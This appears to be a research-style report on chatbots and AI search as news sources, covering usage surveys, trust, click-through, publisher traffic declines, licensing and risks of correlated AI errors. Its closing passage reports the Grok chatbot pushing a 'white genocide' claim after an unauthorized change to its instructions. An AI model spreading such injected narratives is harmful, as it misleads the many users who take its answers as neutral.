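Young people are the most likely to use chatbots for news, with 17% of the youngest group doing so each week, compared with 5% of the oldest. The gap is about as wide between people who are extremely interested in news (19%) and those who are not very interested (7%). People on the far left (16%) and far right (15%) also use chatbots for news more than average, which the Reuters Institute attributes to their greater interest in news. The Online Citizen reports that the heaviest news consumers, whom the survey calls "news lovers", make up 38% of those who get news from AI but 22% of all respondents.

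The typical user therefore knows more about current events than the average participant in an experiment, and may be harder to sway. In the experiment on AI summaries of health issues, those about benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the subject. If chatbots spread to people who seldom follow the news, their effects on readers could grow even if the chatbots stay the same.

About 42% of users ask chatbots follow-up questions about the news, 35% get the latest news, 34% ask for summaries and 30% want a story made easier to understand. A third ask the chatbot how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is limited, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Like Goldman's novice, these users have to decide whether to trust one adviser's account of the others.

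Among people who use chatbots for news in the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% said they wanted more depth or explanation, slightly more than the 39% who said AI was faster than other ways of getting news. But speed is clearly the main reason people give for using AI in general. For *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries in August and September. They found that 64% used AI because it gave faster and easier answers, and 56% because they could interact with it. Only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

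### Why estimates for Britain run from 4% to 21%

In September 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reported on a survey of 5,397 adults in *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026). *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) gives the exact share as 21%, much higher than the *Digital News Report*'s 4%, rising to 37% among people aged 25 to 34. ChatGPT alone accounted for 13%.

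One reason for the gap is that Ofcom asked about the past month and the Reuters Institute about the past week. If everyone in Ofcom's 21% had used AI for news exactly once that month, only about 5% would have done so in any given week. The longer period could explain nearly all of the difference only if almost all of these users got news from AI that rarely, which is unlikely.

The two surveys also define news differently. Ofcom broadened its questions in 2025 to capture news that people come across without looking for it, according to its *News Report 2026*. Reported news consumption then rose on every platform. The *Digital News Report*'s questions are specifically about use for news, according to the Reuters Institute's *United Kingdom* page. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a rail strike will affect a trip on Friday has learned some news, but might not describe that as using ChatGPT for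 news.

Ofcom's way of reaching people probably doesn't explain its higher figure. It conducts about 30% of its adult interviews face to face, which should bring in more people who are rarely online and so, if anything, lower the figure for AI.

Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) reports a July poll that asked 1,690 American adults how often they got news from chatbots. Of these, 61% said "never", 20% "rarely", 15% "sometimes" and 4% "often". The share who get news from chatbots is therefore 39% if it includes everyone who ever does so, 19% if it includes only those who do so at least sometimes, and 4% if it includes only those who do so often. The *Digital News Report*'s weekly figure of 6% falls between the last two.

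The lower numbers are better estimates of how many people regularly get news from a chatbot, while Ofcom's number is a better estimate of how many could have picked up a fact, or a mistake, about current events from one.

### Meeting AI answers by chance

Far more people see AI answers than ask a chatbot for news. In the nine countries that Simon and colleagues surveyed, 57% of people had seen an AI-generated answer in a search engine during the past week. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of American adults saw them often or extremely often in August 2026, up from 45% a year earlier, and that 77% saw them at least sometimes. Eddy notes that the increase may be because the summaries became more common, because people got better at noticing them, or both.

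Those figures cover searches on any subject, including recipes and opening hours, so they don't show how many people read news in an AI search answer. That share is probably well below 57%, especially since Google doesn't show these answers for many searches about breaking news.

The line between news and other information causes a similar problem for chatbots. In the six countries with figures for earlier years, Simon and colleagues found that 38% of people had used AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% in 2024. Only 9% had used it for news, up from 3%. A question about how another country's courts work might count only as information, even if a news story prompted it.

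| Survey | Place | What people reported | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Average of all countries surveyed | Using a chatbot for news | Week | 10% |
| Tobitt, from the same survey | Britain | Using a chatbot for news | Week | 4% |
| Ponsford, from Ofcom's survey | Britain | Using AI to access news | Month | 21% |
| Verasight | United States | Getting news from chatbots at least sometimes | None given | 19% |
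| Simon and colleagues | Six countries | Using AI for news | Week | 9% |
| Simon and colleagues | Six countries | Using AI to get information | Week | 38% |
| Simon and colleagues | Nine countries | Seeing an AI answer in search, on any subject | Week | 57% |
| Eddy | United States | Seeing AI summaries in search at least sometimes | None given | 77% |

People may also be wrong about what they saw. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 29% of French respondents said they had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, although Google had not yet introduced AI Overviews in France. Some had probably used another search engine, but others may have mistaken an ordinary excerpt for AI text. In Eddy's survey, 9% weren't sure how often they saw AI summaries.

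### How many users click through

In the *Digital News Report*, 4% of all respondents across 27 countries, including those who don't use chatbots, said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source. Commentators have often misread this figure. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* put it next to the share of active users who trust AI news, as if both figures described users.

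The 4% figure for regular click-through is a share of everyone surveyed, including the 91% who don't use chatbots for news. Among those who do, Tobitt reports that 42% regularly click through, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea.

The same correction applies to comparisons with older platforms. The Reuters Institute found that 19% of all respondents regularly clicked through from search engines and 17% from social media. Those figures are higher than the 4% for chatbots mainly because many more people use search and social media for news. If 45% of respondents got news through search, 19% of the whole sample would also be about 42% of users. For social media, the rate per user may even be lower than for chatbots. The Online Citizen reports that 54% of people get news from social media and video networks, which would put the rate at roughly 31%, though the 54% covers more platforms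 and a different set of countries.

People who click through from a chatbot also give somewhat different reasons than people who click through from search or social media. The most common reason on every platform is wanting more detail, but 51% of chatbot users gave it, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Chatbot users were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or learn more about its source. They may doubt chatbots more, or the chatbot may already have given them enough detail. They may also be more likely to check news in general, since many of them follow it closely. The percentages cover only people who click, so they don't show how many users verify what they read.

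Other surveys have asked about clicking in different ways. In 2025, the Reuters Institute found that 33% of people who saw AI search answers always or often clicked the links, 37% sometimes did and 28% rarely or never did. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one link to a news outlet or other media source in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The two surveys' results are not directly comparable, because a person who clicks a link in one answer out of five could choose "sometimes" in the first survey and either answer in the second.

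All these figures are self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that respondents may misremember or give the answer that sounds more responsible. When researchers watched people use AI answers in experiments, most did not check most citations. Records of browsing and publisher traffic measure what people do at home better than surveys do.

### Trust among users and everyone else

The *Digital News Report* finds that 20% of respondents trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Among respondents who get news from chatbots, 44% trust it, compared with 17% of those who don't. About nine in ten respondents don't get news this way, so the average mostly reflects their views (0.1 × 44 + 0.9 × 17 is about 20). Tobitt puts trust in AI answers at 6% in Britain, which has the fewest users.

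In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon and colleagues (2026) found that 72% of people who had used AI for news trusted the answers, about the same as for factual questions (75%) and advice (76%). This is much higher than the 44%, probably partly because the question was different. People may trust the answers they have received but still hesitate to say that they trust news from chatbots in general. The 72% also comes from nine mostly wealthy countries, while the 44% comes from a much wider range.

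Neither survey can show whether using AI makes people trust it. Users might trust chatbots because they have found the answers helpful, or might have started using them because they already trusted them. Even a rise in users' trust from one year to the next would not show that use increases trust. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 44 of 100 users and 153 of 900 non-users trust AI news. If 50 of those trusting non-users start using chatbots over the next year, trust rises from 44% to 63% among users (94 of 150) and falls from 17% to 12% among non-users (103 of 850), although nobody has changed their mind.

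Some evidence suggests that people trust chatbots for news before they start using them. In countries where more people trust chatbots for news, more people also tend to use them, and the Reuters Institute found that this relationship is considerably stronger for chatbots than for social media. It attributes this to the fact that people often come across news on social media by accident but have to decide to ask a chatbot. But the same pattern would appear if people in some countries had tried chatbots earlier and come to trust them through use.

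If trust works as a minimum requirement, this explanation can be reconciled with the finding that few people use AI because it is more reliable. People would use chatbots for their speed, but only if they thought chatbots were accurate enough and didn't invent the news.

Non-users may also avoid AI for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who worked with Simon on the 2025 and 2026 surveys, observes in *4 key charts from a new report on generative AI use* that users are far more optimistic about AI than non-users, some of whom may not want to use it at all. To separate the effect of use from these prior attitudes, researchers could question the same people before and after they start using a chatbot, or give access to a randomly chosen group.

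### What regular users say in interviews

Interviewers can ask people why they trust a chatbot's answer and watch them read it. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organization, interviewed 53 people in the United States and India in October 2025 for *Action, Ease & Personalization*. All used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news at least somewhat closely. They shared their screens, showed how they used a chatbot and went back through old conversations. At about the same time, the Northwestern University team that includes Nick Hagar interviewed 20 people.

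CJR reports that Hagar's interviewees knew AI's answers were imperfect but found them convenient enough to accept the risk. All 20 preferred asking AI over going directly to a publisher. They used it to get a quick grasp of a subject, but still turned to established outlets for deeper research or when the stakes were high.

CNTI's interviewees also moved between chatbots, news sites, search engines and official sources, and none relied on chatbots alone to find out what was happening. They used chatbots to get updates on stories they already knew, check suspicious reports, and find background that news reports leave out, such as who a public figure is. Above all, they wanted information they could act on.

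CNTI found that people seldom clicked on links and usually assumed that an answer matched its sources. They checked when an answer contradicted what they believed or when a mistake could have serious consequences, such as in a question about their legal rights. People who check only surprising answers will miss false ones that fit what they already think. Several people compared the replies of two chatbots, which is a weak test if both drew on the same web page.

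The interviewees seldom clicked through, which seems to contradict the survey, where 42% of users said they regularly do. The survey respondents may have exaggerated, or the interviewees may have been unusual. CNTI avoids giving percentages because it interviewed so few people and didn't choose them to represent all users. Still, a researcher's presence should have made people check more than they normally would, which is a reason to take the interviewees' low rate of clicking seriously.

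Many interviewees judged chatbots more leniently than the press. They had received wrong or outdated answers, but none had stopped using chatbots as a result. Most considered the news media in general biased, sensational or driven by profit, but trusted a few outlets they had chosen themselves. They often called those outlets "credible", but almost nobody could explain how to tell whether an outlet was credible.

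Opinions on bias in chatbots varied more. The Northwestern participants described AI as less biased than news publishers. CNTI's participants were divided. Some worried about bias in chatbots, while others, including many in India, saw them as neutral collectors of information. The audit of browser summaries gives the favorable view some support, since it found that the summaries often toned down an article's slant. But a neutral tone doesn't show that the system chose its sources or facts fairly, and a reader who sees only the answer can't tell what it left out.

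### Surveys that publishers commissioned

The click-through figures for ChatGPT, AI Overviews and AI Mode come from the same Ipsos survey for AOP, the publishers' association, that linked trust in an AI answer to trust in the source it cites. Reeves reports that almost half of the people who trusted a source would click on at least one link, while those who completely distrusted it hardly clicked at all. The share who said they would stop at the answer was 32% among people who completely trusted the source and 35% among those who completely distrusted it, a difference too small to mean much in a survey of this size. The published numbers therefore don't support the warning in AOP's introduction to Reeves's article that the more people trust a source, the more likely they are to accept the answer without clicking.

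AOP wants AI companies to pay publishers, and the BBC, which surveyed people about who is to blame for AI errors, has a similar interest. Such interests can influence which questions a sponsor asks and which results it publicizes, but they don't make the numbers wrong.

In AOP's survey, 37% of people, and about 45% of those aged 45 to 54, didn't realize that AI tools sometimes invent information or sources. Hagar's interviewees, who used AI regularly, were aware of this. Simon and colleagues tested people's knowledge of AI with true-or-false questions. Among people equally aware of AI products, those who scored higher used and trusted AI slightly less, mainly because they knew more about its limitations.

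## Browsing records and publisher traffic

Other researchers have recorded what people do online instead of asking them. Some teams install software in volunteers' browsers, while analytics companies count visits to websites. The browser studies cover all kinds of websites, and none reports separate results for news.

### What changes when people start using a chatbot

In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) used American browsing records from the research company Comscore to identify 4,394 people who took up an AI assistant between August 2023 and January 2024. They counted people as having taken one up if they used it for three weeks in a row.

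People who adopt AI may already browse differently from people who don't, so the researchers compared each person's browsing before and after adoption. They used people who hadn't yet adopted it to estimate what would have happened without adoption. In the 12 weeks after adoption, people visited more websites each week than before. They also searched more at first and then less, but those estimates were too noisy to show a lasting change.

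This method removes stable differences between people, but it can't account for why someone starts using a chatbot in a particular week. Someone planning a move, for example, might try ChatGPT and visit more websites because of the move. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge this and don't attribute the increase to AI alone.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes an earlier study in which Nicolas Padilla and colleagues used Comscore records to follow 2,041 people who adopted chatbots during the tools' first year. The adopters' use of search engines hardly changed for about five months, then fell by 21.7%. They typed far fewer questions into search engines but kept using them to reach sites they already knew by name. Gholami's analysis stops at week 12, before the decline in Padilla's data begins, so the two studies may not conflict.

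Padilla's team also found no significant change in traffic to the 500 biggest sites, while traffic to the millions of smallest sites fell by 41.8%. This could also fit Gholami's result, since a person could visit a wider range of sites but open far fewer pages on the small ones.

Gholami and colleagues had more detailed records from 226 Chrome users, starting in May 2025. Those who used chatbots did so in only about 8% of their browsing sessions. They visited an average of 20.8 sites in sessions that combined a chatbot with a search engine, 17.1 in sessions with search alone and about 6 with a chatbot alone. Harder tasks could explain why people used both tools and opened more sites.

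The team also argues that chatbots spread people's visits across more websites than search engines do. But among people who used both, the concentration score was almost the same after a chatbot query (0.639) as after a search (0.644), where 1 would mean every visit went to the same site. The scores count any outside site a person opened within five minutes of the query, whether or not the chatbot had linked to it.

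### Clicks on pages with an AI Overview

The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* that about 18% of the group's Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of their visits to those pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview. Only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview included a click on a source cited in it. People ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

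Google shows AI Overviews more often for questions and long searches, which may need fewer clicks anyway. Someone who asks how old a senator is, for example, only needs a number. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that accounted for each person's habits and the length and grammar of each search. People still clicked less when an AI Overview appeared, although the difference was smaller for longer searches.

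The model can't account for everything a person wanted from a search, and Chapekis and colleagues make no claim about cause. They also collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so they may have misjudged which searches had shown an AI Overview. Random mistakes like these would make the difference look smaller than it was. According to PPC Land, Google said Pew's method was flawed and its set of searches was skewed.

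### Hiding AI Overviews from real users

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured the effect of AI Overviews directly by paying Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 randomly chosen people, the extension hid AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 people saw Google as usual. More than 95% of both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

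PPC Land reports the results from the June 2026 revision of the paper. On searches for which Google produced an AI Overview, people who could see it made an average of 0.37 clicks to outside websites, compared with 0.62 among people for whom it was hidden, a reduction of about 40%. Showing the AI Overview also raised the share of searches that led to no outside website from 54% to 73%. On searches that produced no AI Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension had no other effect.

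The relative reduction is close to the difference Pew recorded, which suggests the type of search explains only a small part of Pew's result. The overall loss is smaller because Google produced an AI Overview for only about two-fifths of searches. Across all searches in the April draft, users averaged 0.52 clicks per search with AI Overviews visible and 0.64 with them hidden, a reduction of just under a fifth. The two groups searched about equally often, so people did not make up for the missing clicks by searching more.

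Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5 and gave similar ratings for the quality of information and how easy it was to find. Agarwal and Sen conclude that AI Overviews take visits away from websites without measurably improving the user's experience. But people who didn't notice that anything was missing had little reason to change their ratings. The ratings also don't show whether AI Overviews saved people time or gave them the right answers.

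Google has said that people who click after seeing an AI Overview are more engaged. The experiment didn't support this, since the two groups were about equally likely to leave a page quickly and spent about the same amount of time on pages. In an essay for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen add that links inside AI Overviews accounted for only about 8% of clicks.

The researchers sent a third group to Google's AI Mode for every query. This group made even fewer outside visits, 0.36 per search compared with 0.53 in the ordinary group, and was much less satisfied. Many participants dropped out or bypassed the extension, so the researchers treat these results as exploratory.

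The effect may also vary by website. Wikipedia could lose visits when an AI Overview answers the question, but it could also gain some because AI Overviews often cite it. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages, which AI Overviews presumably hadn't affected. Other researchers had found that engagement on Reddit increased, but this study found no such benefit for Wikipedia. However, Agarwal and Sen point out that something else could have changed traffic in one language but not the others during the same period. None of these studies shows how much traffic a newspaper loses.

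### What people ask chatbots about politics

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify what people wrote in 4.3 million publicly released conversations with chatbots between 2023 and 2025. About 3.9% of the conversations touched on politics. People asked for information or an explanation in 64.7% of the political messages, for help with writing in 13%, and for help with a document, such as a summary or translation, in 11.8%. They expressed an opinion or made an argument in only 9.4%.

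Most real political use of AI is therefore more like looking something up than like the debates in Hackenburg's persuasion experiments. It also includes more than news. Zu counted help with government forms and benefits as political, and only 4.8% of the political conversations in the largest collection were about elections.

After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, Americans' political messages to a chatbot became more opinionated and emotional, though they didn't bring up politics much more often. Zu found no similar change in other countries.

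These conversations don't represent all users, because they come from people who agreed to release them or shared them publicly. Politics appeared in 18.7% of the conversations people shared by link, but only 3.3% of those from the largest collection. Zu also classified only the users' messages, so the study can't show whether the answers were accurate or what people learned from them.

### The fall in visits to news sites

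The most widely quoted traffic figures come from Chartbeat, a company that measures visits for publishers. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025. Visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones, fell by 21%.

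November 2024 was an unusually busy month for news because of the American presidential election. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* that search visits were down only 21% since May 2023, which implies that they had risen by about 18% before the fall began. But the election can't explain the whole drop, because Chartbeat found a similar 34% fall between December 2024 and December 2025.

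Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) breaks down Chartbeat's data by publisher size. Over two years, search visits fell by 60% for small publishers, which have 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, by 47% for medium-sized ones and by 22% for large ones. The publishers include health and gardening advice sites, so the figure for small publishers isn't a measure of local news.

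Total page views fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considers normal for a year without a major election. Search supplies only part of a site's audience. If search brought in 18% of page views, for example, losing a third of those views would reduce the total by 6%.

Search visits to publishers continued to fall in 2026. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that by September they were down 40% from a year earlier, while direct visits and visits from privately shared links grew. By the third quarter, search supplied 12% of page views for North American publishers, according to *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026). Southern notes that a smaller share doesn't by itself prove that search sent fewer visitors.

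In August 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) reported that Google's share of traffic to 565 American and British news sites had held steady, but that figure included Google's Discover feed. At more than 400 other publishers, Discover's share of Google traffic had risen from 37% in 2023 to about 68%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Traffic To News Publishers Drops From 51% To 27%*. Growth in Discover could therefore have hidden a fall in search traffic at the 565 sites.

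Counts of all visits to the largest news sites show bigger losses than Chartbeat's 6%. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic from 2024 peak*, reports that visits to the 50 biggest American news sites fell by 37% between July 2024 and July 2026. CNN's visits from search fell by 61%. But the comparison starts in the month when a gunman wounded Trump and Joe Biden left the presidential race. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, report a similar fall of 30% up to August 2026, but their comparison also starts during major political news, in the election month of November 2024.

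Rijo (2026) reports in *NYT traffic gains 11%* that ten of the 50 biggest English-language news sites, including the *New York Times*, still gained readers in October 2026.

Chatbots send back very few of the missing visitors. Abu-Fadel puts generative AI's share of visits to the 50 American sites at 0.4%. In Chartbeat's data, visitors from AI platforms view fewer pages per article on news sites than on sites with practical advice, perhaps because on news sites they only want to check a fact.

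### How much of the fall is due to AI

The experiment allows a rough estimate of how much AI Overviews could have contributed to the one-third fall in Chartbeat's data. If an AI Overview removes 40% of the clicks from a search, about 83% of a news site's search visits would have to come from searches with AI Overviews to produce a 33% fall (0.33 ÷ 0.40). Google shows AI Overviews on a far smaller share of searches, and seldom on breaking news. It also launched them in May 2024, so they were already reducing clicks when Chartbeat's comparison began. AI Overviews can't be the only cause unless people looking for news react to them much more strongly than Agarwal and Sen's participants did.

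The limits on breaking news don't protect a newspaper's explainers, health advice and old articles, which answer the kinds of questions that often produce an AI Overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) also found that some kinds of search produce AI Overviews much less often than others, and attributed this to editorial choices that Google hasn't disclosed.

Changes in Google's rankings are another possible cause, since a lower-ranked article gets fewer clicks whether or not an AI answer appears above it. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google made a major change to its ranking system in August 2024, three months after it launched AI Overviews, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Owen (2026), in *Most major U.K. news publishers saw Google search visibility fall in 2026*, reports that most big British publishers became less visible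 in search results in 2026.

People were also leaving news sites before AI Overviews existed. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* found that direct visits to publishers were falling before May 2024, while visits from search were stable. The *Digital News Report* reached a similar conclusion from its surveys. PPC Land (2026) reports that the share of people using news sites and apps fell by 5 percentage points between 2023 and 2026, largely because younger people left, while social media and video platforms gained users.

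In Chartbeat's data, search visits fell much more than total page views, and direct visits grew. A general loss of interest in news would not explain this pattern, so something specific to search probably accounts for much of the decline in search visits. It could be AI Overviews, lower rankings, or people asking a chatbot instead of Google, but the traffic records can't show how much each contributed.

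Google disputes that there has been a general decline. Its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that the number of clicks to websites was "relatively stable", according to an article in UCLA Anderson Review. That could be true of the web as a whole even if news publishers lost visits. The same article cites the marketing agency Seer Interactive, which found that people clicked 41% less often over a year even on searches without AI Overview. But Seer's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) reports that the click rate on such searches rose from 2.8% in January 2025 to 3.8% in February 2026, so the agency's data don't show a steady decline.

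### From fewer visits to less reporting

Publishers worry that if they lose visitors, they will have less money for reporting and AI systems will have fewer reports to draw on. Researchers have measured only some of the steps in that argument.

| Step | Evidence | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers reduce clicks | Agarwal and Sen's experiment | Measured for websites in general |
| News sites lose visits as a result | Chartbeat's traffic records | The fall is measured, AI's part in it is inferred |
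| Publishers earn less | Advertising data and company accounts | Partly measured |
| Newsrooms shrink | Job cuts at individual companies | The cuts are measured, their cause is partly inferred |
| Newsrooms publish fewer original reports | No direct count | Inferred |
| AI systems have less to draw on | Errors when systems can't find a good source | Inferred |

The effect on advertising is the easiest to trace, because publishers earn money when people open pages with ads. At least half of the pages AI Overviews cite carry display ads, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Padilla and colleagues found that people loaded significantly fewer display ads after adopting a chatbot, but the study didn't measure news publishers' earnings.

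A publisher that loses visits can also lose future subscribers, since people are unlikely to pay for an outlet they never read. But a publisher can lose search traffic and still make more money. Search once supplied most visits to the magazine publisher Condé Nast but now supplies only a quarter. The company still increased its revenue in 2025 through subscriptions, events and licensing, according to PPC Land.

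UCLA Anderson Review reports that *Business Insider*'s search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company then cut 21% of its staff. AI Overviews existed for only the last year of that period, so they can't account for the whole fall. Flynn and Fischer also link layoffs and mergers at digital publishers to falling traffic, but a weak advertising market or a poor business decision can cause them too.

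The number of original reports may not fall as fast as the number of employees. A publisher could first cut the people who rewrite other outlets' stories, or use AI to help a smaller staff do more. But 67% of the 280 media leaders in the Reuters Institute's survey say AI has not let them cut any jobs so far.

Losing reporters would affect some kinds of information more than others. NASA would still publish an account of a failed Artemis rehearsal, and an AI assistant could find it. But a sheriff's office might not explain a decision about an avalanche unless a reporter asked. If nobody publishes the answer, an assistant can't retrieve it and may use an older or weaker source instead, which is already a common cause of errors about the news.

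### What licensing can replace

AI companies can return some of the lost income to publishers by paying to use their work. Google is testing such payments, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). But at most a fifth of the media leaders in the Reuters Institute's survey expected substantial income from AI companies in 2026.

In their essay, Agarwal and Sen argue that licensing can make up for some lost advertising, but doesn't help a publisher get to know its readers or turn them into subscribers. Paying per citation would have the same weakness, because people rarely click on citations. Large publishers are also in a better position to negotiate, while Chartbeat's data suggest that small ones have lost the largest share of their search visits. Licensing could therefore help the industry while doing little for the publishers with the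 greatest losses.

In June 2026 Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to credit publishers with clear links in its AI answers and to let them withhold their articles from its AI search features. Google has up to nine months to comply. Withholding articles won't necessarily bring readers back, because Google can still write an answer from other sites and show it above the publisher's link. If many good outlets withhold their work, the answers could also get worse.

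## Arguments about the resilience of public knowledge

Public resilience is a society's ability to correct its mistakes, which requires people to notice false claims, have a way to contest them, and have other sources to turn to when one fails. A country of well-informed people can still be bad at this. Researchers can't run a ten-year experiment in which only half a country gets its news from chatbots, so claims about resilience rest mostly on argument, simple models and a few documented cases.

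### When everyone asks the same system

Suppose five friends want to know whether a bridge has reopened, and each consults a different source that is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly three friends are wrong is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, since there are ten ways to pick the three. Including the cases where four or five are wrong, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time, so the friends can almost always rely on it.

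Now suppose all five friends ask the same assistant, which is wrong only 5% of the time. Each friend is half as likely to be mistaken, but they are all mistaken together, so the majority is wrong 5% of the time, almost six times as often as with independent sources. They also always agree, whereas friends with independent sources disagree about 41% of the time, which gives them a reason to look again.

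The example assumes that the question has two possible answers, that the friends compare what they've read and that their sources make unrelated mistakes. The last assumption often fails because many news outlets print the same news agency's report. If errors in that report account for half of each outlet's mistakes, a majority of the friends is wrong about 5.1% of the time, nearly the same as with one assistant. If all five outlets print the report unchanged, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and the assistant is the better choice.

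An assistant doesn't always tell everyone the same thing. When Full Fact repeated its questions every day, a few chatbots changed their answers. If an assistant's mistakes fell on users at random, a majority of the five friends would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Real assistants make both random and shared mistakes. A slip in wording may affect one user, but if the system can't open any recent report on the bridge, everyone who asks may get the same outdated answer.

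| Where the five friends get their answer | Each friend is wrong | The majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent sources | 10% | 0.9% |
| Five outlets that owe half their errors to one agency report | 10% | 5.1% |
| Five outlets that print one agency report unchanged | 10% | 10% |
| One assistant that tells everyone the same thing | 5% | 5% |
| One assistant whose mistakes fall on users at random | 5% | 0.1% |
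| Two friends share an assistant, three use independent sources | 5% or 10% | 1.5% |

Checking one AI assistant's answer against another's may help less than people expect. Kim's *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The tasks didn't involve searching for news, where two systems can also go wrong by finding the same bad page.

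*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) uses the term "epistemic monoculture" for what could happen if people who consult language models stop making independent errors. The danger is greater if people take agreement as proof. United Nations University's *Invisible Handshake* warns that repeated errors can seem accurate, especially in fields such as law and medicine, where mistakes can go uncorrected for a long time.

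Disagreement also helps people correct each other. *Will AI make everything more correlated* gives the example of Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users add context or criticism to a post. The feature depends on some users seeing the post differently from the rest. If everyone checked the post with the same assistant, and the assistant was wrong, there might be nobody to write the note.

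However, people seldom settle facts by majority. A driver deciding whether to head for the bridge acts alone, and is better off with a source that is wrong 5% of the time than with one that is wrong 10%. Assistants may also become more accurate than the group's majority. In the example, that would take an error rate below 0.9%, while the best chatbot in Suzgun and colleagues' test of February 2026 got 4.4% of the multiple-choice questions wrong. A company can also correct a shared mistake for everyone who asks later, but not for people who have already read the wrong answer.

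### Different people, different answers

The opposite worry is fragmentation, in which people could over time lose the common set of facts they need to disagree productively. People who read the same newspaper can argue about the same article, but two people who ask chatbots about an event may never see the same text. Chatbots draw on different pools of sources, partly because publishers block some AI companies and not others. They can also adapt answers using information about the user.

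*Exploring Engagement With Complex Information* (Taddicken, Greussing and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which Katherine FitzGerald and colleagues put conspiratorial questions to seven AI tools. The responses varied considerably between tools and topics, because the companies' safeguards covered some conspiracy theories better than others. One chatbot could therefore correct a person's suspicion while another encourages the same suspicion in someone else.

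The evidence on tailoring arguments to the listener is less alarming. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, tailoring made arguments only slightly more persuasive. In an experiment in China described by Taddicken and colleagues, Qi Xi and colleagues used a conversational AI to change views of genetically modified food. The conversations improved attitudes, but tailoring them helped only when the system used both demographic details and the person's view of the risks. Even then, it helped mainly people whose view of the risks was already positive. None of these experiments tested an assistant with years of information about its user or measured whether people still agreed on basic facts.

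Two assistants can also cite entirely different pages and still report the same facts, such as the correct launch date in a story about the Artemis delay. People already got different versions of the news from cable channels and social feeds, so it is fairer to compare AI news with those than with a town where everyone read one paper. Browser summaries may even reduce fragmentation a little, because they tone down some of the slant that makes outlets' accounts differ.

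Shared error and fragmentation can't both be at their worst on the same question. Suppose three assistants each serve a third of the public, and each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. Most of the public is then wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But the three assistants disagree about 14% of the time, so more people argue over facts. The same differences also allow people to discover mistakes. If the assistants all made the same mistakes, these arguments would stop and most errors would go unnoticed.

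Both problems could still occur together on different parts of one story. Every assistant might give the same outdated death toll for an avalanche, while one user reads mostly about careless guides and another mostly about bad forecasts. People would then disagree about the cause without questioning the death toll. Nobody has measured how common this is. If people stay loyal to one assistant and dismiss the others, as some do with television channels, disagreement between assistants won't expose anyone's mistakes.

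### Who can steer the answers

It is hard to influence hundreds of newspapers at once. If most people get their facts from four or five AI systems, an owner, a government or a propagandist has fewer targets, and whoever influences one of them reaches millions of people through answers that seem neutral.

A chatbot's owner has the most direct control over what it says. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Users on X noticed quickly because the remarks were out of place. If the change had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, it would have been much harder to spot.

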